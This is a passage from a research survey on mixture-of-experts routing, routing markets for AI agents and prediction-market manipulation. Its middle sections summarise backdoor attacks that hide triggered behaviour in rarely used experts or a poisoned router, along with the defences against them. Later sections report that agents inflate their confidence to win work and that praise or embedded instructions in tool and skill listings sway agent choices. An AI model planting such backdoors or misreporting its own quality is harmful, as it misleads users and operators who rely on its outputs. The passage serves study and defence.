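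Large open models use both approaches. According to Hou and Yurtsever, the penalty remains one of the dominant methods, while DeepSeek-V3 uses bias-based balancing and Meituan's LongCat uses a variant of it. Hou and Yurtsever proposed changing the bias in proportion to the imbalance instead of by a fixed amount. In one set of tests, they trained models with 16 to 64 experts and abruptly switched the training data to computer code halfway through. Their version came closer to restoring balance than either established method and predicted text with similar accuracy.

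None of these methods gives the router information about which expert would have done best. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that balancing losses depend on router scores and overall traffic, not on how well the unchosen experts would have handled a token. These losses give rarely used experts more training, but many tokens can still be badly routed when the load is balanced.

### Balanced traffic and unequal influence

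Two experts can process the same number of tokens and have very different effects on the output. Researchers usually measure an expert's effect by ablation, which means removing the expert and seeing how much worse the model gets. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of "super experts" can account for a large part of a model's performance.

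| Model | Super experts removed | Average score before | After | After removing random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 was tested on harder reasoning problems than the other three models, and without its super experts it solved none of the problems from a well-known mathematics competition. Removing Qwen3's super experts lowered its score on school-level maths problems from 89.6 to 42.4.

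Super experts produce extremely large outputs. The largest from Qwen3's three super experts were 744, 540 and 430, while no other expert exceeded 63.5. Later layers carry these values forward, and the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, relies on them to focus on a few fixed tokens when no others are relevant. Removing the experts destroys this pattern, so they seem to matter because the rest of the network depends on them, rather than because they hold special knowledge about mathematics. The same experts stood out across different kinds of text, and in both the base models and the versions with further training.

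Most other experts are easy to replace. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed active experts from OLMoE, which uses eight per token in each layer. Removing seven of the eight at a single layer made the correct next token, on average, at most about 8 per cent less likely in the early layers they tested and about 35 per cent less likely in the last layer.

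They also tested whether simple statistics could identify the important experts. In three models, they ranked the active experts at 200 token positions by traffic, output size and two other measures, then compared the damage from removing the highest-ranked with the damage from removing the lowest-ranked. No measure reliably predicted the damage in any layer tested.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that super experts have huge outputs, because the two studies tested different things. Su and colleagues removed an expert from the whole model, while Engmann and colleagues removed one at a single token. Engmann and colleagues also sampled only five layers per model. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only model in both studies, their sample left out the two layers that contain the super experts. Output size can therefore identify a few extreme experts and still be useless for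 ranking the rest.

*What Gets Activated* (2026) likewise found that experts had very uneven influence in three models, although no single expert dominated every layer. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports a "standing committee" of experts that handles text on all subjects, but its evidence comes mainly from routing statistics. The paper did not systematically compare removing the committee with removing experts outside it that were used equally often.

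An expert that receives little traffic can also be influential, and a load-balancing report would not reveal this. Developers often shrink models by deleting the least-used experts, and *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) shows that this can delete super experts too.

### Poisoned experts

An attacker could exploit this gap by hiding harmful behaviour in an expert that few tokens reach. In the usual threat model, someone downloads an open model, alters it and publishes it as an improved version. The altered model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

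In *BadMoE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) altered two experts that the target task rarely used, along with the attention modules in the rest of the model, but left the router unchanged. They chose triggers that tended to activate those experts. With 1 per cent of the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time on most tasks across Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE. Its lowest success rate was 62 per cent, for Mixtral on classifying emotions in tweets. On clean inputs for the classification tasks, the altered models' accuracy was at most one percentage point below that of models fine-tuned the same way without poison. On an unrelated task, sorting product reviews, accuracy fell by 2.8 points for OLMoE and rose by 2.5 for Mixtral.

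The attack worked without the altered experts dominating the routing. With the trigger present, they contributed about 4 per cent of the attacked layer's output in OLMoE and 3 per cent in DeepSeek-MoE, averaged over all the tokens in a prompt. But when Wang and colleagues restored the two experts' original weights, successful attacks fell from at least 196 out of 200 to zero in every model, while restoring two other experts made no difference. Sending clean inputs to the altered experts never produced the attacker's answer, so the trigger had to do more than route inputs to them.

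Backdoor attacks on these models can succeed without exploiting sparse routing. A fixed trigger phrase, with changes spread over all the experts in the layer, worked at least 98 per cent of the time when there was no defence. Triggers chosen to suit the router were harder to filter out. A filter that deletes odd-looking words cut the fixed phrase's success rate by about 60 percentage points, but cut that of the chosen triggers by at most 19.

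Seven general-purpose defences, including further training on clean data, mostly failed, and the attack still worked more than 80 per cent of the time. Two defences designed for mixture-of-experts models did better, at a price:

| Defence | Mixtral: attack success | Mixtral: review accuracy | OLMoE: attack success | OLMoE: review accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74.8% | 100% | 52.0% |
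| Delete rarely used experts | 0% | 46.3% | 0% | 24.0% |
| Redirect tokens away from them | 18% | 56.3% | 0.5% | 47.0% |

Redirecting tokens looks most practical for models with many experts, where losing a few per layer matters less. A defender who has a trusted copy of the original model can also compare the suspect model with it. This comparison correctly located the two altered experts, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a malicious change from ordinary fine-tuning. Restoring the original experts is therefore the safest choice, although it discards any real improvements made to them.

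*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes BadSwitch, an attack that assumes the attacker has more control. The attacker trains the model on data that is half poisoned and restricts triggered inputs to a chosen group of experts. The attack succeeded 90 to 100 per cent of the time on classification tasks. On clean inputs, accuracy on news classification fell from 89 to 75 per cent in a Qwen model and from 64 to 54 per cent in a DeepSeek model, but rose slightly in Google's Switch Transformer. A word filter and retraining on clean data only partly helped, leaving success rates of 65 to 94 per cent in the Switch Transformer.

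Wang and colleagues later retested an adapted version of BadSwitch without the routing restriction, and its success rate was between 0 and 16 per cent. Running a downloaded model with standard routing code therefore removes most of the threat from BadSwitch, but it wouldn't stop BadMoE, which works through the normal router.

### A poisoned router

*Trigger the Straggler* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Load Hijack, an attack that alters only the router and aims to slow the system down. Large models spread their experts over several GPUs, and each layer has to wait for the slowest GPU. The attacker publishes a model whose router sends almost all tokens to experts on one GPU when a trigger appears.

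In three models, the chosen experts received 92 to 96 per cent of the assignments on triggered inputs, compared with 6 to 25 per cent in the original models. On a four-GPU system running Mixtral, the 99th-percentile wait for a first token grew by 43 per cent and throughput fell by 14 per cent.

This is the most complete capture of routing in any of these experiments, yet it barely changed Mixtral's answers. With the trigger present, Mixtral scored 73.6 per cent on a common-sense test, compared with 73.8 for the original model. But in BadMoE, experts that supplied only a few per cent of a layer's output determined the answer. Monitoring the traffic to each expert can protect a system's speed, but it is a poor way to tell which experts control the output.

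On clean inputs, Mixtral lost at most 0.4 percentage points on two question-answering tests, while Qwen lost almost 4 on each. But Mixtral's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary web text rose from 9.1 to 12.2.

Zhang and colleagues tested an alarm that goes off when one GPU receives more than 1.3 times its fair share of the work. The ratio was 1.04 for normal traffic and 3.78 for fully triggered traffic. When only a tenth of the traffic was triggered, it was 1.21, too low to set off the alarm. Repairing the router worked much better. They retrained it for 2.8 hours on ordinary text with the load-balancing penalty, without knowing the trigger. The chosen experts' share of triggered assignments fell from 94.5 to 24.3 per cent, almost the same as in the original model, but perplexity recovered only to 11.2. They also assumed that the publisher knows which GPU will hold which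 experts. Moving experts around might therefore prevent the attack, but they didn't test this.

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. *SEAL* (2026) trains a small add-on for the shared expert so that the model's refusal of harmful requests depends less on which other experts are active. This deliberately gives one component influence over every token, which makes refusals harder to bypass by changing the routing but gives attackers more reason to target the shared expert.

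### Experts from different owners

In all these attacks, one party controls a whole model before publishing it. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), several parties can contribute parts of one model. It is meant for organizations such as hospitals or publishers that can't share their data. Each organization starts from the same public model, trains its own expert on its private data while the public parts stay frozen, and hands over the finished expert. The full version combines a public expert with seven others, four of which are active for each token. Its average score over 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

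Each contributor also supplies the vector wᵢ that the router uses to score its expert, so it can influence which tokens its expert receives. The same problem arises when a router chooses between whole models. Suppose the public expert scores 2.0 on a token and a contributor's expert scores 1.5. If the contributor doubles the length of its vector, its expert's score becomes 3.0, although the expert is no better. FlexOlmo subtracts a fixed amount from each outside expert's score because the contributors' experts never compete with one another during training, but a contributor can offset a fixed deduction by making its vector longer. Whoever assembles the model could give all the vectors the same length, but each contributor would still choose its vector's direction, and so the kinds of token its expert attracts.

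An optional last step retrains all the routing vectors on public text, which raised the average score from 51.3 to 52.4. This might also correct a routing vector that scores its expert too highly, as retraining the router did for Load Hijack. However, each contributor helps choose the public text that represents its private data, and retraining the vectors doesn't change the experts.

No study appears to have tested a hostile contribution to a model assembled this way. Shi and colleagues tested whether outsiders could extract a contributor's training data, and recovered 0.7 per cent of the sampled documents from the combined model. The BadMoE results don't transfer directly, because the attacker in that study controlled the whole model and altered the attention modules, which a FlexOlmo contributor can't touch. The attacker also chose to leave the router unchanged, whereas a FlexOlmo contributor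 supplies part of it.

FlexOlmo makes it easy to remove a contribution. When Shi and colleagues took out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. An operator could measure each contributor's influence on ordinary inputs in the same way, by comparing the model with and without that contributor's expert. But this test would probably miss a hidden trigger. When Wang and colleagues ran 2,464 ordinary inputs through each of their three backdoored models, only one input set off the attacker's response, and it did so in only one model.

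## Can a model or agent win work by exaggerating its own quality?

A contributor to FlexOlmo can draw more tokens to its expert by lengthening the vector that the router uses to score it. Attracting work may be even easier when a router chooses between whole models, agents or tools, because the router often relies on a description that the provider wrote.

These routers choose before any candidate has produced an answer, so they can't compare finished answers as a combining model does. Running every candidate first would defeat the purpose, which is to save money by using only one. A platform with a fixed list of models can test each one in advance. But an agent that searches a public registry may find many candidates that nobody has tested on its task, and it often has little information about them beyond their listings.

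*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) compares the standard formats for these listings. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, a listing gives a tool's name, description, inputs and outputs. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a card that lists its skills. Neither format has a field for how often the tool or agent is right, what evidence supports its claims or when those claims expire. A reliable agent and a poor one can therefore publish the same listing. Exaggeration may also be unintentional, because language models are poor judges of their own competence.

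### When the highest claim wins

A router that always picks the highest self-reported score can do worse than one that picks at random. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten candidates whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which gave them the highest reported scores. Each routing method then handled 100 tasks.

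| How the router chose | Mean quality | Tasks sent to inflaters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest self-reported score | 0.55 | 100% |
| Highest verified score | 0.95 | 0% |

The result depends on several assumptions. The candidates that inflated their scores were weak. If they had been better than average, the router would have beaten random choice despite the false scores. The router also never learned from its results. The "verified" scores were the candidates' true quality, so the 0.95 figure assumes perfect verification.

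Prakash also varied the size of the pool, the share of candidates that inflated their scores, and the size of the inflation. Choosing by self-reported scores did worse than choosing at random in 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly when at least 30 per cent of candidates inflated their scores by a medium or large amount. It did worse than choosing by verified scores in all 36.

A small test with real models gives only weak support. The candidates were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a version of Haiku that was limited to one or two sentences per answer but claimed the highest score. On ten reasoning tasks, the restricted Haiku got all the work and averaged 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 for random choice. Sending everything to Sonnet, the best model, also averaged 9.30, so verification did no better than random choice. Sonnet judged all the answers, including its own.

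Over time, exaggeration may also drive good providers away. Mittal borrows this argument from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and will pay only an average price. If a reliable agent gets no more work than one that merely claims to be reliable, its provider has no reason to pay for a better model or more testing. In a simulation, agents were right 92 per cent of the time if their providers invested in quality and 55 per cent if they didn't. Half the providers invested at the start, but almost none did after a few rounds without checks. When the loss from a false claim was 1.5 times the gain, 58 per cent invested. Mittal chose the accuracy rates, the starting share and the size of the loss, so the simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't measure the size of the effect in a real market.

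### Praise and position

Many agents have no scores to compare and choose tools by reading their listings. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested whether praise affects their choice. Each trial gave a model one request and two tool listings, and the model had to call one of the tools. The listings differed in one way, such as added praise ("A world-class weather forecast tool") or a checkable specification (a forecast grid resolution of 9 km). Wang ran each pair in both orders and fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

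Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models. A specification raised it by 28 points for nano and about 40 for mini, and a single superlative raised it about as much as the specification in both models. This is gaming in the strict sense, because the praise contained no information about what the tool could do.

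Praise could also win work for a tool that could not do it. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised nano's rate of wrong choices from 16 to 51 per cent and mini's from 0 to 21 per cent. In one test, the task involved a 300 MB file, and one tool accepted files of up to 5 MB while the other accepted up to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80 per cent of the time with it. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise.

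Listing order mattered even more. When the two listings were identical, both models chose the first about 86 per cent of the time. In an earlier exploratory study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21 per cent of the time, so the best position depends on the model.

The main results cover only two small models and a choice between two tools. On three applications that Wang held back until the end, the effect of praise was somewhat smaller, at 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. In the exploratory study, all five models chose the listing with more sales language in most trials, at rates between 68 and 95 per cent. That listing was also longer and contained words that hinted at better performance, so praise may not explain the whole difference.

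A provider that doesn't exaggerate is at a disadvantage if its rivals do. Wang calculates that with two tools and a model like nano, a provider gains by adding praise, whatever the other provider does, as long as the praise costs less than 92 per cent of the value of the provider's fair share of the traffic. If both add praise, their shares are equal again, but each has borne the cost.

Skills are packages of instructions and files that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) copied 100 popular skills for email, travel, tax, health and prompts from ClawHub, a skill registry, and added one sentence to each copy's description. The sentence exaggerated what the skill could do, told the agent to use it, or claimed that it was well maintained or trustworthy. An agent then chose between the original and the altered copy, which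 worked identically.

GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B each made 2,000 choices, with four versions of each skill and five requests per version. On average, they chose the altered copy 77.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the wording made no difference. Exaggerated abilities and direct instructions had the largest effects. Since the choice was always between two versions of the same skill, the experiment didn't measure how often a bad skill would beat a better one.

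The gain can be larger when there are more candidates. In *ToolTweak* (2025), repeatedly rewording a tool's name and description raised its selection rate from about 20 per cent to as much as 81 per cent. Wording that worked on open models often worked on closed ones too.

A listing must also appear in the search results before an agent can choose it. Saha and colleagues tested altered listings on their own computers with a ranking formula like ClawHub's, which counts downloads as well as relevance. Those with an average number of downloads beat the baseline 74 per cent of the time.

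These experiments used real models, and Saha and colleagues started from real listings, but none measured how often providers win work this way in practice. Wang cites a survey of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers that found at least one quality problem in 97.1 per cent of the descriptions, but those problems weren't necessarily exaggerations. Saha and colleagues cite incidents on ClawHub, including one known as ClawHavoc, in which skills delivered malware or stole passwords. These show that hostile listings reach real registries, but not that exaggerated quality claims attracted users to them.

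### Auctions for routing work

A proper scoring rule may not stop an agent from overstating its confidence if the agent's report also decides who gets the work. Suppose a platform applies the quadratic penalty to every agent's stated confidence, and an agent has a 60 per cent chance of solving a task. Claiming 80 per cent adds (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04, to its expected penalty. The agent still gains by exaggerating if the higher claim wins the job and the job is worth more than 0.04 on the same scale.

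In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language model agents systematically inflated their confidence when it determined who got the work. The paper's mechanism adjusts the rewards to cancel what an agent gains from winning the work, and audits answers regardless of the confidence reported. Agents inflated their confidence much less under this mechanism when they also had help working out what each report would earn them. The mechanism's guarantee doesn't cover collusion or benefits from outside the platform.

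Providers can also compete on price. In a reverse auction, the lowest bid wins, and under the second-price rule the winner is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid. Suppose three providers, X, Y and Z, compete for a task where a correct answer is worth 10 cents to the buyer.

| Provider | Chance of a right answer | Cost | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 4 cents | 5 cents |
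| Y | 80% | 5 cents | 3 cents |
| Z | 40% | 2 cents | 2 cents |

If all three bid their costs, Z wins and receives 4 cents, which is X's bid. Z can't gain by bidding 3 cents, because it would still win and receive 4 cents. If it bid 4.5 cents, it would lose the job and its profit of 2 cents. X could win by bidding 1 cent, but it would receive only 2 cents for work that costs it 4. A provider's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives, so each does best by bidding its true cost.

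The auction has still chosen the worst model. The buyer pays 4 cents for an answer worth 4 cents on average, and so gains nothing. A second-price auction on its own gives providers a reason to be honest about cost, but it doesn't take quality into account.

### Measuring quality instead of asking about it

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) adds a minimum quality to the auction. The platform first sends one query to each provider. It grades the answers it receives and excludes a provider once its record is clearly below the minimum. If the minimum is 70 per cent, the platform eventually excludes Z. X then wins and receives 5 cents, and the buyer gains 4 cents on average. A provider can't gain by exaggerating its quality because the platform never uses the provider's own estimate.

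Rontogiannis and colleagues tested the platform on 70,000 simulated queries, using recorded answers from Llama and Qwen models. By the end, at least 96 per cent of the queries went to the cheapest provider that met the minimum. But this provider became the most used only after about 10,000 queries on school mathematics and 30,000 on graduate-level science. One of the science models was just 3.7 percentage points below the minimum, and the platform took about 11,000 queries to exclude it.

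Users paid 10 per cent less than the list price for science but 51 per cent more for mathematics, where the next qualified provider was much more expensive. All the simulated providers bid their estimated costs, so the experiment tested how well the platform learns, not whether real providers would be honest.

The truthfulness theorem applies to providers that judge each bidding strategy by its worst case and don't know their rivals' costs, their rivals' quality or how many queries remain. Providers that know the number of queries can gain by misreporting, but the gain per query shrinks towards zero as that number grows.

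The analysis also assumes that quality doesn't change, so a provider could earn a good record and then switch to a cheaper model. Suppose a provider has answered 10,000 queries with 90 per cent accuracy and switches to a model that is right half the time. If the minimum accuracy is 80 per cent, the provider's average stays above it for about 3,300 more queries. The platform also pays its maximum price for each provider's first query, so someone who registered under many names could collect that payment many times.

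### Noisy estimates and imperfect evaluation

Learning about every provider takes many queries, and a provider may already know which tasks its model handles well. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, therefore let providers predict their own success but make them pay for exaggerating. Their mechanism, EA-RAM, works as follows:

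1. Each provider reports a chance of success p and a cost c.
2. The buyer computes the score Vp − c, where V is the value of a right answer, and gives the work to the provider with the highest positive score.
3. An evaluator accepts or rejects the answer.
4. The winner receives V if the evaluator accepts the answer and nothing if it doesn't, minus the runner-up's score in either case.

In the example, X wins with a score of 5, and the runner-up, Y, has a score of 3. X receives 7 cents if the evaluator accepts its answer and pays 3 cents if it doesn't. With a 90 per cent chance of acceptance, X receives 6 cents on average and makes a profit of 2. Suppose Z claims a 90 per cent chance of success instead of 40. Its score rises to 7 and it wins, but the runner-up's score is now 5. Z's expected profit is

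0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 − 2 = −3 cents

Chen and colleagues proved that a provider does best by reporting the score it expects to deserve, based on its own estimate of the chance that the evaluator will accept its answer. This holds even if the provider's estimate is wrong or the evaluator misjudges answers. The theorem assumes that providers care only about average profit, that the buyer publishes a fixed evaluator and payment rule in advance, and that rivals' bids tell a provider nothing new about its own chance of acceptance. If rivals' bids would change a provider's estimate by at most 5 percentage points, and V is 10 cents, the provider can gain at most half a cent by misreporting.

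If the evaluator makes mistakes, a provider can win with worse answers even when it honestly reports how often the evaluator will accept them. Suppose the evaluator accepts 80 per cent of Z's answers although only 40 per cent are right. Z's honest score is 10 × 0.8 − 2 = 6, which beats X's score of 5. Z makes an average profit of 1 cent without misreporting anything, and the buyer gets the worst model. Chen and colleagues showed that the average loss from choosing the wrong provider grows at most in proportion to the errors of the evaluator and the providers. They also warn that providers may optimize for the evaluator instead of the user's needs.

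EA-RAM had a better average trade-off between cost and quality than five existing routers on all six benchmarks, using recorded results from 11 language models, although its lead was sometimes tiny. Its average quality score on school mathematics was 0.673, compared with 0.656 for the best alternative. The simulated providers reported their predictions honestly, so these tests don't show how well the payments deter exaggeration. The rule requires providers to pay when the evaluator rejects their answers, which may mean collecting deposits in advance.

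### Workflows with several steps

When a task has several steps, choosing the cheapest provider for each one separately can be wasteful, because a new provider has to process all the text from earlier steps, while the previous one could reuse some of its work. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an auction called STAR that assigns all the steps together.

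Each provider reports its cost per unit of work, and STAR pays it, for each unit, the highest cost it could have reported without losing that unit. Suppose a provider's true cost is 2 cents per unit. It gets three units if it reports less than 3 cents, one unit if it reports between 3 and 4, and none above that. If it reports its true cost, it receives 3 cents for each of two units and 4 for the third, or 10 cents, and makes a profit of 4. If it reports 3.5 cents, it gets only one unit, receives 4 cents and makes a profit of 2.

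STAR's theorem assumes that providers keep only their cost per unit private. The amount of work in each step and the list of providers able to do it must be public and fixed beforehand, and the system must find the exact best assignment. STAR therefore doesn't deal with exaggerated quality, and someone else has to decide which providers are good enough.

STAR also minimises the buyer's average payment if the buyer knows each provider's cost distribution and the providers' costs are independent of one another. In synthetic tests, it lowered payments compared with a simpler truthful auction by 22 to 31 per cent when the distributions differed strongly between providers, and by 1.5 to 3.3 per cent when they were similar.

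None of the three auctions has a guarantee against collusion. Their theorems address whether one provider can gain by changing its own reports while the others leave theirs unchanged. In the EA-RAM example, if Y agrees to stay out, the runner-up's score falls from 3 to 2. X then earns an extra cent per query, which it can share with Y. Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that their second-price payments may be open to collusion.

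### Cheaper measures

Operators can also make exaggeration less effective without running an auction.

| Measure | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verified scores | Simulation with perfect verification | Mean quality of 0.95, compared with 0.55 for self-reported scores |
| Structured fields without sales text | Two models, tools with numerical limits | Right tool chosen 88% of the time instead of 49% (nano), and 100% instead of 89% (mini) |
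| "Sponsored" label | Five models, exploratory | Promoted tool's share fell by 26 to 34 points in four models and by 3 in the fifth |
| Warning in the prompt | Five models, exploratory | Promoted tool's share fell by 12 points in one model and hardly changed in four |
| Paraphrasing or filtering odd wording | *ToolTweak* experiments | Agents chose more evenly among similar tools |
| Randomized order | Not tested as a remedy | Unknown |
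| Trial tasks | Theory and a stylized simulation | Unknown for real agents |

Structured fields are the most promising measure tested on real models. A registry might show "maximum file size: 5 MB" in a separate field instead of leaving the provider to mention it in a paragraph. When the descriptions contained no praise, nano already chose the right tool 84 per cent of the time from ordinary text, so the fields helped mainly by making praise less effective. For mini, the benefit came from removing the sales text. A provider can still put a false number in a field, and Wang didn't test verification.

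Randomizing the order would stop a provider from gaining a lasting advantage from its position. It wouldn't help an agent recognize the better tool, so some users would still get the worse one by chance.

A platform can also correct self-reported confidence using an agent's record. *Agora* (2026) does this before agents bid for parts of a task, so an agent can't win simply by being overconfident. It matched or beat comparable routers on five main benchmarks. But the correction needs a lot of data and is less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where *Agora* can fall back on the strongest agent.

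A buyer can test an agent, even one with no track record, by giving it questions with known answers before trusting it with real work. If the trial has 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time passes about 96 per cent of trials, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time passes only about 5 per cent. A short trial can therefore expose a large exaggeration, but it can't reliably distinguish an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time from one that is right 85 per cent.

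Mittal proposes that independent testers publish signed results that others can reproduce, so that the trials don't have to be repeated for every buyer. A tester could still collude with a provider by choosing questions that suit that provider's model. A provider could also pass the test and then replace the model, so Mittal recommends that results expire after a set time and whenever the underlying model changes.

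## Can a single trader control a prediction market's price?

A rich enough trader can push a prediction market's price to a false level. To make the market show an 80 per cent chance, the trader has to buy contracts until the price gets there, and loses that money if the event doesn't happen, whereas an agent that exaggerates its quality in a listing usually pays nothing. How long the false price lasts depends on how much money the other traders have and whether they trust their own information more than the price.

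### Wealth as weight

Suppose a contract pays one dollar if it rains. At a price of 59 cents, traders who think the chance of rain is above 59 per cent want to buy, and those who think it is lower want to sell. The price settles where the amounts traders want to buy and sell are equal, so it depends on how much each trader is willing to bet as well as on what each believes.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assumed that every trader follows the Kelly criterion, a rule that chooses the size of each bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. A trader with belief p who faces a lower price m bets this fraction of its wealth:

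(p − m) / (1 − m)

A trader whose belief is below the price bets (m − p)/m on the other side. The bets balance when the price is

m = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where wᵢ is trader i's share of all the traders' wealth. If the three rain forecasters from the first section were traders with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the money, the price would be 59 cents, exactly what a linear pool with those weights returns. A, who believes 60 per cent, would bet about 2 per cent of its money on rain. B would bet 27 per cent of its money on rain and C 32 per cent against it.

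When the market settles, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability it gave the actual outcome, divided by the price. If it rains, A's share rises to 50.8 per cent, B's to 35.6 per cent, and C's falls to 13.6 per cent. This is the same update as in a Bayesian mixture, and the same limit on total log loss applies, with each trader's starting share of the money as its prior weight.

The market therefore shares the mixture's weakness, because a trader can earn money on trivial questions and then spend it to create a false price. Unlike a forecaster in a mixture, a trader can also bring in money from elsewhere instead of earning it in the market first.

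Suppose A, with half the money, bets as if it believed the chance of rain was 90 per cent. The price rises from 59 to 74 cents, and A now stands to lose 62 per cent of its money if it stays dry. A can move the price further if the others stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, as many bettors do. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that each trader's weight in the price is then proportional to its wealth times the fraction it uses. If B and C bet a fifth of the Kelly amount while A bets all of it, A's weight is 83 per cent and the price is 85 cents.

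The theorem assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price. This is reasonable for small traders but not for one trying to move the price. The formula therefore shows how far A can push the price against ordinary bettors, but not A's best strategy.

### The cost of moving a price

In a market with few traders, an order may find nobody on the other side. Hanson's market scoring rule avoids this with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. In the logarithmic version, which *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes, a trader who moves an outcome's probability from p to p′ receives

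b ln(p′ / p)

if that outcome occurs. The constant b sets the market's liquidity, meaning how much money it takes to move the price.

With b = 100, a trader who moves the probability of an event from 50 to 80 per cent gains 100 ln(0.8/0.5), or 47.0, if the event happens. If it doesn't, the result is 100 ln(0.2/0.5), a loss of 91.6, because the trader moved the probability of "no" from 50 to 20 per cent. This is the same as paying 91.6 for 138.6 shares that each pay 1 if the event happens. The share price rises from 0.50 to 0.80 during the purchase and averages 0.66.

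If the true chance is 80 per cent, the trader expects to gain 19.3. If it is 50 per cent, the trader expects

0.5 × 47.0 − 0.5 × 91.6 = −22.3

All these amounts grow in proportion to b:

| b | Cost of moving 50% to 80% | Shares bought | Expected loss if the true chance is 50% | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 13.9 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 91.6 | 138.6 | 22.3 | 69.3 |
| 1,000 | 916 | 1,386 | 223 | 693 |

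The last column is b ln 2, the largest loss the market maker can suffer on a yes-or-no question. The sponsor has to cover that loss, so making a market more expensive to manipulate also makes it more expensive to run. Moving the price to a more extreme level also costs the trader more. With b at 100, moving it from 50 to 95 per cent costs 230, and the trader's expected loss is 83 if the true chance is 50 per cent.

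Someone with enough money can therefore set any price between zero and one, at least until the next trade, but keeping it there is harder. A trader who believes the chance is 50 per cent can pay 47.0 for shares in "no", which moves the price from 0.80 back to 0.50. This trader expects to gain 22.3, the same amount the manipulator expects to lose. If the manipulator has to push the price up ten times, its expected loss is 223.

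### Bluffing by traders who want only profit

A trader with no interest in a false price may still create one temporarily if it can trade again later. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) defines bluffing as betting against one's own information to deceive later traders and profit from their mistakes. Under a market scoring rule, honesty is the best choice for a trader's last trade, but not always for earlier ones.

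Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' information is related. In one of the paper's examples, customers bet on whether a factory used good materials. A product has a 1 per cent chance of breaking in its first month if the materials were good and 10 per cent if they were bad, and each customer knows only whether their own product broke. Chen and colleagues proved that honest trading is the only equilibrium in this example, meaning the only set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing their own. Each customer has evidence about the same hidden fact, so it is profitable to trade before somebody else reveals similar evidence.

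In another example, voters bet on an election. Each knows only their own vote, the votes are independent, and together they decide the result. Honest trading is not an equilibrium here. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) attributes the difference to complementary information, where each piece is worth more when combined with the other. A trader would therefore rather go second, and one who has to go first has a reason to hide what they know.

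Suppose Alice and Bob each know one vote on a proposal. The proposal has a 90 per cent chance of passing if both votes are yes, 50 per cent if one is, and 10 per cent if neither is. The price starts at 50 per cent, and b is 100. Alice knows that the vote she has seen is yes, and she believes the chance of passing is 70 per cent. She trades first, Bob trades second, and Alice can trade again after him.

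| Alice's first trade | Expected result of first trade | Expected result of second trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 50% to 70% | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Bluff: 50% to 30% | −26 | +44 | +18 |

If she is honest, Bob adds his own information and leaves her nothing to correct. If she bluffs and he believes her, he moves the price to 50 per cent when the correct figure is 90, or to 10 per cent when it is 50. She then profits by moving the price to the correct figure.

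Bob would learn not to take Alice's trades at face value, so this exact trick can't keep working. But his suspicion wouldn't make her trade honestly. Chen and colleagues showed that when traders have independent information and can keep trading forever, no equilibrium reveals everything they know in a finite number of trades.

They proposed a discounted scoring rule, which pays less for later trades. In the example, Alice would no longer gain by bluffing if the market paid less than about 77 per cent as much for her second trade as for her first. With the discount, the price approaches the fully informed price exponentially fast in any equilibrium. But a trader who receives real news late also earns less for sharing it.

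### Can a manipulator make the price more accurate?

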